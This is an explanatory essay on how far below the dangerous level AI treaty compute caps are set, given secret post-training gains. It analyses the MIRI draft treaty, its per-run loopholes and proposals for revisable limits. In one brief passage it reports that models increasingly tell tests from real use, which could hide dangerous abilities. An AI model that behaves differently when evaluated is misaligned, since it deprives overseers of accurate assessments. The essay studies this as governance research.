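# Safety margins for post-training gains in AI treaty compute caps

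## Training compute, post-training and the need for a margin

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and for large models the total is a 1 followed by more than twenty zeros. Several proposed international agreements would prohibit any training above a set total, called a compute cap. Their proponents want to prevent, or at least delay, AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists caps from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range.

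A developer can improve a finished model using a small fraction of the compute that went into training it. A state could cheat by doing this in secret to a model it had trained openly and within the rules. The cap therefore has to be set below the amount of compute that people think is dangerous. The margin is the ratio of that amount to the cap.

### How a model is made

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages in plain terms.

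In pretraining, the first stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the model and adjust its weights to capture the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fitted to any particular job.

Post-training is everything done to the weights after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. People can score the attempts, or an automatic check can do so where one exists, as it does for much of mathematics and programming.

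A developer can also improve a model without changing its weights, through better prompts or scaffolding, which is software that lets the model search the web, keep notes or carry out a plan over many steps. Recent "reasoning" models combine both kinds of improvement. Post-training teaches them to work through intermediate steps, and they then use more computing power to answer each question. Since January 2025, in the report's assessment, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs.

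Post-training has usually used much less compute than pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).

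Post-training may not remain such a small share of compute for developers who want the most out of a model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked lines of play, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, varying how they split the compute between the stages. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. They also found that models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. If that holds at scale, a cap on pretraining also limits later secret post-training, because a weaker base model gains less from the same amount of it. This is a large extrapolation, since their biggest pretraining runs used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 15,000 times less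 than a cap of 10²⁴. The only test outside chess was a single model trained on mathematical text, which showed the same pattern.

### Why limit compute and not capability

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to limit what models can do. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits compute instead, because nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. After training, it may be too late. If a finished model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, states have to control its use as well as its training, which is far more intrusive.

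Testing finished models also has problems. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's real-world performance or risk. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. There is also no agreed capability threshold to test against. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that AI companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

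Compute is easier on most of these counts, as Heim and Koessler explain. Developers can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so because they have to budget for it. One Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the total.

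Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to check the total without seeing the code or the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets others verify the register, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

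Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the errors a model makes, and for a given method a developer cannot cut compute without losing performance. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that early versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the score jumped.

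Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk, a criticism with considerable support. They were also writing about domestic regulation, where crossing the threshold brings closer scrutiny. A treaty that prohibits everything above a threshold relies on that threshold much more heavily than they would.

### The violation in question

A state could declare a training run just under the cap, let inspectors approve and monitor it, and produce a base model that complies with the treaty. Evaluators might test that model and find nothing alarming. Out of the inspectors' sight, the state could then fine-tune a copy or apply reinforcement learning on the tasks it cares about. The resulting model could be as capable as one that would have needed several times the permitted compute, without the state ever doing a training run above the cap.

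The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its main cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. They measure chips in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. They calculate that 16 such chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 1% of the cap, or 10²² FLOP, in about a week. The same chips would need two years to reach the cap itself. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

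Verification methods are mostly designed to detect larger uses of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors need not monitor smaller activities. DeepSeek's 100,000 chip-hours would occupy 2,000 chips for about two days. Compute accounting has the same limitation. A register that explains 97% of a large data centre's chip-hours could rule out a second pretraining run, but the other 3% could still be enough for a good deal of post-training.

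Some post-training might not even breach a treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run below 10²² FLOP needs no report or approval. The EU's AI Act, which uses compute to decide which models face extra duties, counts post-training compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it is small next to pretraining, and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so constant re-measurement would be a burden. This choice matters less for a treaty than it seems to, because a counting rule would not restrain a state that has already decided to break the treaty in secret.

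Covert post-training would still be risky for the violator. Baker and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services, and people can expose a secret project however few chips it uses. But no one knows how often that would happen, so it is prudent to assume that the secret work succeeds and to set the cap low enough that the improved model would still be tolerable.

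### The margin as an inequality

Four quantities are enough to state the requirement:

- P is the cap, in FLOP.
- G is the compute-equivalent gain from post-training: the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement.
- A is the gain from better training methods and data since the cap was set, expressed as a factor in the same way.
- D is the training compute at which capability becomes dangerous under the original methods.

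A state that trains at the cap and then does everything it can has a model equivalent to one trained with P × G × A operations under the original methods. The agreement holds only if that is still short of the dangerous level:

P × G × A < D

Dividing both sides by P gives the margin:

D / P > G × A

If G is 10 and A is 3, for instance, the cap would have to be less than one-thirtieth of the dangerous level. Because the gains multiply, two errors that each look modest can together use up the whole margin.

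The quantities in the formula are hard to estimate. G has to be the most a skilled and well-funded violator could achieve, and it should include prompts, tools and added software, since a violator would use them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, but that range combines very different kinds of enhancement.

Reinforcement learning works best where software can check an answer, so G is probably larger for programming than for work whose results take months to judge. G also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt, but for the larger models it did little to raise the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts. A violator who can make many attempts and recognise a success would therefore gain less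 from the training than the single-attempt figure implies.

G may also depend on P. Shen and colleagues found that better base models improve faster, and if this carries over to large models, an estimate of G from small models would be too low for a model trained near the cap. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot raise a model above its teacher, so the possible gain depends on the best teacher still available, and most proposals would leave existing models in use.

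A starts at 1 on the day the parties set the cap and then grows about threefold a year, according to the historical estimate Scher and colleagues use. Their draft would restrict research into training methods largely to keep A low. Without such a restriction, any fixed margin will eventually run out.

Combining G with D can count part of the post-training gain twice. Most evidence about how dangerous models are at a given scale comes from released models, whose developers had already applied ordinary post-training. If D is based on that evidence, G should cover only what a violator could add beyond ordinary post-training. If D refers to base models, G should cover the full gain. Proposals that give a margin without specifying whether D refers to base models or post-trained ones are hard to compare.

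Scher and colleagues state that nobody knows D, the scale of training that would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. There is also no reason to expect a single value, since a model may become dangerous in cyberattacks, biology and the automation of AI research at different amounts of compute. The inequality has to hold for each danger, with its own D and G, so the cap must satisfy the strictest case. For any guess at D, the formula shows how far below it the cap has to be.

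People who accept these points still disagree about what to do. Scher and colleagues cite uncertainty about D as a reason for a low ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Heim and Koessler would use compute to identify models for closer examination, base restrictions on tests of those models, and revise the threshold as evidence comes in. A treaty could adopt this approach by adjusting its limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, recommends that companies in several countries keep scaling up slowly under an international deal, with AI research open to all and a standing threat to computing power called "mutually assured compute destruction".

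## The case for a cap far below today's frontier models

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs of a size many companies had already carried out. Scher and colleagues wrote it for a world whose leaders have come to fear artificial superintelligence. They define this as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades, and they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify this. Readers who think the risk is much smaller will probably reject the treaty, but they can still judge the reasoning about the cap.

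### The three limits

Article IV prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance and proceeds under monitoring. Anyone may do a smaller run without reporting it.

The definitions in Article II are broad. A training run is any process that adjusts a model's parameters through learning or search, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both count. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Parties count operations as half-precision equivalents or as the total in whatever format the chips used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the count by using less precise arithmetic. Prompts, tools and added software fall outside the limits because they don't change the parameters.

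For a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer submits the training code, an estimate of the total compute and access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the training site, and either country can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist, which the treaty's technical body maintains. That body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also authorise exceptions for work such as medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

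Article XIII allows the technical body to test models trained within the limits and to revise those limits based on the results. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues expect training methods to keep improving somewhat despite the treaty, and they want the body to notice these improvements. They also want it to track elicitation, since someone might find a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better on a critical test. This is the part of the draft most relevant to G, the gain a violator could add to a finished model.

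As drafted, Article XIII has two weaknesses. It covers only models that come from declared training or post-training, so an existing model that nobody has trained further falls outside it, although the commentary mentions old models. Its rules for revision could also delay a necessary tightening. In an emergency the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would equally protect a limit that tests had shown to be too high.

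The three limits have not changed since an earlier version accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The training clause of that version, *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, had looser procedures. A single international agency would have reviewed declared runs, and a run could go ahead if the agency had neither responded nor asked for more time within thirty days. The clause had no whitelist. The later changes to these procedures matter for post-training because post-training runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP are legal only with approval. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats all three limits, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published that July keeps 10²⁴ FLOP as the cap and 10²² FLOP as the level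 where monitoring starts.

### Why the drafters put the cap so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published alongside the draft, explains the team's choice. The aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. A cap that is too low would forgo a great deal of value and one that is too high could be disastrous, but nobody knows where the line falls.

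The obvious way to look for the right cap is to use scaling laws, which companies use to forecast a large model's error rate from small experiments. Negotiators would also have to work out what a given error rate means for practical abilities such as doing AI research. Benchmarks could provide that link, but only if they reflect real work, and researchers find such benchmarks very hard to build. Scaling laws also assume fixed training methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI suggests that predictions might become reliable if a halt stopped that improvement. If so, negotiators would know more about the right cap some years into the treaty than when they signed it, which is a reason to start low.

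States can raise a cap that turns out to be too low, but if it is too high, someone may train a dangerous model before anyone realises, and MIRI doubts that states could then contain it. Scher and colleagues add that a model able to do AI research could find more efficient training methods, which would make up for limits on hardware. A, the gain from better methods, would then grow faster and weaken the cap further. MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog, who should brake because they know there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is.

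This is a good argument for putting the cap below one's best guess of the dangerous level, but it doesn't show how far below. The analogy with the driver supports a more cautious cap of 10²³ or 10²² FLOP just as well. The drafters stop at 10²⁴ because they judge that models at that scale, with present methods, are not dangerous, and because they do not want to give up more than they must.

The team had two further reasons for caution in 2025. First, frontier models seemed close to some dangerous abilities. According to MIRI, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside those companies. Second, the team imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, by which time a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP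 would be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025, and perhaps much more.

A higher cap would be easier to verify, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. MIRI acknowledges this but gives it little weight. It chose to start monitoring at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

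### Precedents in arms control

Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties to show that states have accepted numerical limits, including limits below what they already had. Numerical limits leave less room for disputes over meaning than descriptive ones. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

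The drafters claim only that the precedents show such provisions are politically and practically possible, not that they would work for AI. The 150-kiloton limit is the closest parallel, since it restricted a measurable activity to slow the development of something worse. But negotiators in 1974 had a good idea of what a 150-kiloton explosion does, while nobody has a comparable idea of what a future model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could do after a determined state had improved it.

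The naval treaty also applied to ships already afloat, whereas the MIRI draft leaves existing models in use. This matters more for the margin than the cap does.

### What the buffer covers

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. It is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current methods, and it provides "a buffer against algorithmic progress". In the margin formula, D / P > G × A, they justify the gap between the cap P and the dangerous level D by algorithmic progress, A, and do not mention the gain from post-training, G. No figure in the draft, its commentary or the companion post is based on a measured post-training gain.

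The drafters know about this problem. MIRI lists gains outside pretraining among the limitations of compute thresholds, noting that researchers have studied the relation between compute and ability fairly well for pretraining but much less for post-training or for running finished models. Scher and colleagues warn that a discovery that made much better use of fine-tuning compute would be a major risk to the agreement, partly because it might come with little notice. The team has also hosted a fellowship project on the related problem of models that use more compute to answer each question. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines that trend in relation to the draft's three limits, though it does not necessarily represent MIRI's opinion.

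The drafters' figures give a rough lower bound for the margin. According to MIRI, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training by 2025. If none of them was dangerous, as the team believed, then D was above 10²⁵ FLOP for the methods of the time, which is at least ten times the cap. Companies had already applied ordinary post-training to those models, so the factor of ten has to cover only better methods and any further gains a violator could add. If methods improve threefold a year, the usual estimate, a delay of one to two years would use up a factor of three to nine before the treaty started. A later MIRI analysis suggests the rate may be much faster.

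The true margin could be far larger, because D may be well above 10²⁵ FLOP. The drafters think it probably is, but they do not claim to know. MIRI describes its limits as two gambles, both only about superintelligence. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to produce it with the methods available when the treaty begins. The second is that secret research afterwards would not make 10²² FLOP enough.

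### Models that already exist

The 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 would all stay legal. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have published the weights of many of these models, so no government can stop people from using them. They think governments can stop people from changing them much, which is the purpose of the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training. That limit is the only barrier to further training of an existing model, since the larger cap applies to new models.

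A violator would therefore have little reason to start from a new model at the cap when it could use the strongest existing model it can get, which might have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For that violator, P in the formula is the compute that went into the existing model, so lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would not increase the margin. The low cap does stop anyone from training a new frontier model with better methods. But the starting point for post-training depends mostly on how far companies have got when the treaty takes effect, so each year of delay shrinks the margin through both better methods and stronger existing models.

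The limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, is harder to assess than the cap. The limit equals 10% of the original training compute for a new model at the cap, 2.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and less than 1% for the 30 or so models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It is therefore proportionally tighter for the larger models, which matter most.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1-Zero, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is almost exactly the proposed limit. By this estimate, one run at the limit is still enough to turn a good general model into a reasoning model, using methods that are now well over a year old. A stronger starting model might gain more from the same compute, as Shen and colleagues found with small chess models.

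The table shows how long it would take to reach these limits in secret on 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. The drafters assume that the chips run in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which is the same rate as full use in half precision. Scher and colleagues calculated the first and last columns, and the middle one follows from them.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
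|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 730 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days |

The 16-chip rule works fairly well for new models, because a two-year run would be unprecedented and MIRI thinks someone might detect it. It works less well for post-training, because the same 16 chips reach the limit for existing models in about ten weeks. A hundred chips reach it in twelve days, and the drafters expect that finding clusters below that size may be quite difficult. The table shows the best case for a violator, since small clusters may lack the memory to train the largest models efficiently, but a safety margin has to allow for that case.

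Another gap in the draft is that Articles II and IV set every limit per run, and no article adds up successive runs on the same model. Ten post-training runs of just under 10²³ FLOP would together use almost 10²⁴ FLOP without any of them exceeding a limit. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each one, so they could stop the total from building up, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A cluster of 16 chips can do about fifty runs of just under that size in a year, totaling about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the post-training limit. The drafters' research restrictions might catch some of these runs if they involved new methods.

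Under the current text, a state could add a large amount of post-training to an existing model without breaking any of the numerical limits, so the parties might have no violation to cite. A rule that counted all post-training on a model and its copies would close this gap in principle, but it would be awkward to apply to published models, which thousands of people modify independently.

### Whether existing models are safe to keep

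The treatment of existing models depends on the premise, which MIRI stated in November 2025, that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Scher and colleagues wrote more cautiously that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much simply by running. If existing models could do this, a treaty that limited only training would come too late.

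In September 2026 OpenAI designated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Under an agreement that took effect today, Astra would count as an existing model, so OpenAI could keep running it and, with the inspectors' approval, post-train it with up to 10²³ FLOP at a time.

Whether this refutes the premise depends on what counts as dangerous. The draft defines superintelligence by the ability to destroy humanity, and great skill at cyberattacks falls well short of that. Scher and colleagues expect humanity could probably survive most disasters that people cause with AI, including large cyberattacks, and they wrote the treaty mainly to prevent AI systems from taking control. On that reading, the premise could still hold despite OpenAI's designation. But the cap's stated aim is to avoid substantially increasing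 catastrophic risk, and a model with critical cyber abilities plausibly does increase it. On this broader reading, at least one existing model may already be past D for one danger, in which case no cap on new training can preserve a margin.

OpenAI's designation is a company's judgement of its own product and does not give a figure in FLOP. It still weakens the lower bound calculated above, which assumed that no model above 10²⁵ FLOP was dangerous. That assumption was reasonable for 2025 models and a treaty aimed at superintelligence, but a negotiator in late 2026 would have to defend it again for each danger.

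Controls on use could deal with a dangerous model that already exists, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard it would be to monitor use. Some companies already do so, for instance to detect attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know whether this monitoring is comprehensive or would work with more capable models. They warn that waiting would make verification harder and might make it impossible. The case for signing early is therefore stronger than the case for any particular cap, because a cap's usefulness depends on which models exist when it takes effect.

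### Objections that the limits are too low, or too high

When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one reader compared the cap with existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. MIRI's cap is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's, so politicians may consider it far outside the range of acceptable policy. The reader supported the proposal and suspected that political feasibility, rather than safety analysis, had determined the legal thresholds. One author agreed and hoped the post would be useful to current regulators because the team had concentrated on safety.

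Comparing the proposed cap with the EU and California thresholds is more useful for judging its political prospects than for judging danger. The EU and California use their thresholds to identify models that need extra scrutiny, and developers remain free to train above them. If a regulator sets such a threshold too high, it can lower it later and examine models that have already crossed it. Under a prohibition meant to prevent an irreversible mistake, that kind of correction may come too late. But the gap between the cap and these thresholds is a real obstacle to adoption, because governments would be banning training runs they now allow without special duties.

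Another reader objected to the 16-chip limit. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 chips at half use would need roughly 2,000 years to match one. The reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would still take some fifty years to produce a frontier model even if training methods became ten times more efficient. An author replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of cap. Someone who thinks models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are safe will find 16 chips absurdly strict, but the drafters were trying to enforce a cap 500 times lower.

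The objection is right that the absence of catastrophe is evidence about D, but that evidence covers only models as companies released them, and a violator would develop them further. The allowance for better methods is also very small. At threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, not fifty, so the reader's larger cluster would be safe only if the ban on research worked almost perfectly. The calculation also covers only training a new model from scratch. With 64 chips, a violator could complete 10²³ FLOP of post-training on an existing model in about 18 days.

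A third reader thought the limits might be much too high, because superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours' work for a single H100. The reader argued that no government could enforce a cap that low, so any plan should avoid needing one. The comment contains no evidence for the figure, which is 10,000 times below the proposed cap and 100 times below the scale at which models have so far seemed harmless. But if it were right, 16 chips could train a superintelligence in less than two hours. The treaty would then have to rely entirely on its restrictions on research, because inspectors could not check a cap set below that level.

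## The case for limits adjusted as models are tested

The MIRI draft allows for revision, but only as a safeguard for a cap chosen in advance. Other researchers would make revision the main mechanism. They doubt that any one FLOP threshold can accurately mark where danger begins for years, so they would start with a provisional limit and adjust it as they learn what models trained under it can do.

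### Why compute is a loose guide to capability

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, sets out the criticism. It is based largely on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm. Developers can make a model more capable without more pretraining by cleaning the data, fine-tuning, training on the outputs of a stronger model, or letting the model use tools and reason step by step. The paper points out that Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and that Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

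These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Parameter count doesn't determine training compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more data, and the small models in these pairs are newer. Much of the difference therefore comes from A, the gain from better methods over time, rather than from changes a violator could make to a finished model. Cohere also has a commercial interest in light regulation. Still, the examples show that a fixed limit can become badly outdated.

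Cohere's other complaint is that risk depends on the training data, where the model is used and the developer's safety work, as well as on capability. This matters a lot for harms such as bias and misinformation, which Cohere thinks regulators neglect, but less for a treaty against catastrophe. Its warning about gaming thresholds applies to both. A threshold gives developers a reason to stop pretraining just short of it and put their effort into post-training. That is legal, but the safety margin has to cover developers who use post-training in a similar way to violate the treaty.

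In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the link between pretraining and capability is weakening, and that developers can achieve only so much by enlarging pretraining alone. He cites an estimate that the world's text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and leading models already train on about 15 trillion. Companies had reportedly found their largest recent runs disappointing and were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. If progress comes from longer reasoning, more developers can reach the frontier, and regulators can no longer find them by looking for the biggest training runs.

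In January 2025, Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had reached its limit, but his conclusion does not depend on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that gains now come increasingly from post-training and computation at the time of use. But the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that a limit on pretraining may still restrict what comes after it. The main consequence for the margin is that G, the post-training gain, changes as developers get better at post-training, so an estimate from 2025 may already be too low.

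### Who would move the limit, and how fast

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a ban that the parties would review every year. Another 2023 proposal would raise the limit slightly every day and cut it quickly after the discovery of a more efficient way to train. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would have an international agency adjust the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", whose threshold triggers audits instead of a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers when to relax an existing limit.

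| Proposal | Limit | Who can change it | How quickly | Does post-training count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | The parties review it and an agency adjusts it | Review at least once a year | Not specified |
| Daily-rise proposal, 2023 | No figure | Rises on a schedule; an expert board votes on cuts | Daily rises, very rapid cuts | Yes, including the base model |
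| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | International agency | No timetable | Yes, in one running total |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | No figure | National AI safety institutes | No timetable | The institutes decide |
| Finke | No figure; assumes a cap like MIRI's | The parties, on conditions a new body proposes | After five years | Not specified |

Miotti and Wasil start with the same 10²⁴ FLOP cap as the MIRI draft and expect the cap to fall. They expect dangerous systems to need less compute over time, partly because of new prompting techniques. Their text does not specify how the parties would vote on a change. A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of the compute used, so a model below the cap could still become illegal because of what it can do.

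Their ban covers possession and use as well as development, so, read literally, it would outlaw every existing model above the limit. In principle, this removes the problem in the MIRI draft, under which a violator can start from a legal model far above the cap. In practice, governments would have to withdraw products that many people use and find a way to delete weights that anyone can download.

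The small daily rise is meant to prevent a sudden jump to much larger runs, which may happen if a treaty freezes the limit for years and then ends. Inspectors would watch every run above a lower threshold, test the model at several points during training, and pause the run if they saw evidence of danger. The count would include all the computation used to develop a model since 2021, including the computation behind any model that generated its training data. The drawback is that better methods already let developers build more capable models under a fixed limit, and the daily rise adds to those gains. Safety then depends on fast cuts to the limit, and the board can only respond to discoveries it knows about. A state that found a more efficient method in secret would benefit from the daily rise without triggering a cut.

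Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. His second limit, on the speed at which anyone may run a model, equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. At that speed, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly four months. The speed limit directly addresses Caputo's concern, because it restricts systems that get their ability by computing more for each answer. The agency could lower both limits to make up for better algorithms. It could raise them only if that were safe, and Aguirre suggests a standard of evidence close to mathematical proof.

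The MIRI draft limits each post-training run separately and never adds them up. Aguirre's running total closes this gap by adding the compute for fine-tuning and data preparation to the compute for the original model. A distilled model's total also includes the compute of the model it was distilled from. But a running total doesn't measure how much the added compute changes what a model can do. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would have added less than 4% to the total, yet it produced a reasoning model.

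Aguirre would sort models below the limits by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer planning a model strong in all three would need approval for its safety plan before training and a documented case that the model is safe, including against misuse, before release. Much of the protection would come from judgements about particular models, so less would depend on the compute limit.

Scholefield and colleagues rely on such judgements even more. They leave the threshold to the institutes. Above it, public evaluators would examine the model at intervals during development, and states would pause the work if the evaluators found an unacceptable risk. Evaluators with the deepest access could fine-tune the model themselves, so they could measure part of G instead of guessing it.

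Much then depends on what evaluators do with an unclear result. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show a model is dangerous before they can stop it, so he wants tests whose results would persuade politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could cause harm with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide evidence of safety, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Training would stop after an inconclusive test if developers bear the burden of proof, but it would continue if governments do, and the margin would then have to be wide enough to allow for that.

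### Raising the limit again

Finke studied earlier treaties, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most dealt only with a state that wanted to leave early. He recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

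Finke considers several conditions for lifting the limit and finds problems with each. If the limit lapsed on a known date, developers could spend the waiting time preparing for a larger run. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an accident on purpose. A test of resistance to misuse is more precise, but he cites a system that no tester broke on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours. After its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days.

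A state could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose that notice period to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one. He would leave the clause out if no outsider could catch up.

Finke notes that a compute limit does not stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving, but his recommendations cover only raising the limit, not lowering it. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, A would reach 243. A limit that began 200 times below the dangerous level would lose its whole margin by the end of the term, even before counting any post-training gain. To last until the new conditions are ready, his scheme therefore needs either the kind of research restrictions MIRI proposes or regular cuts to the limit.

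The proposals also differ in what happens when states cannot agree on a revision. The cap stays where it is under the MIRI draft and keeps rising under the daily-rise proposal, while under Finke's proposal the agreement expires. States that disagree about the risk will also disagree about revisions, so this default may affect the actual margin more than the formal procedure does.

### How the EU treats modified models

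The EU's AI Act is the main example so far of a legal compute threshold that officials can change. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms, makes that necessary.

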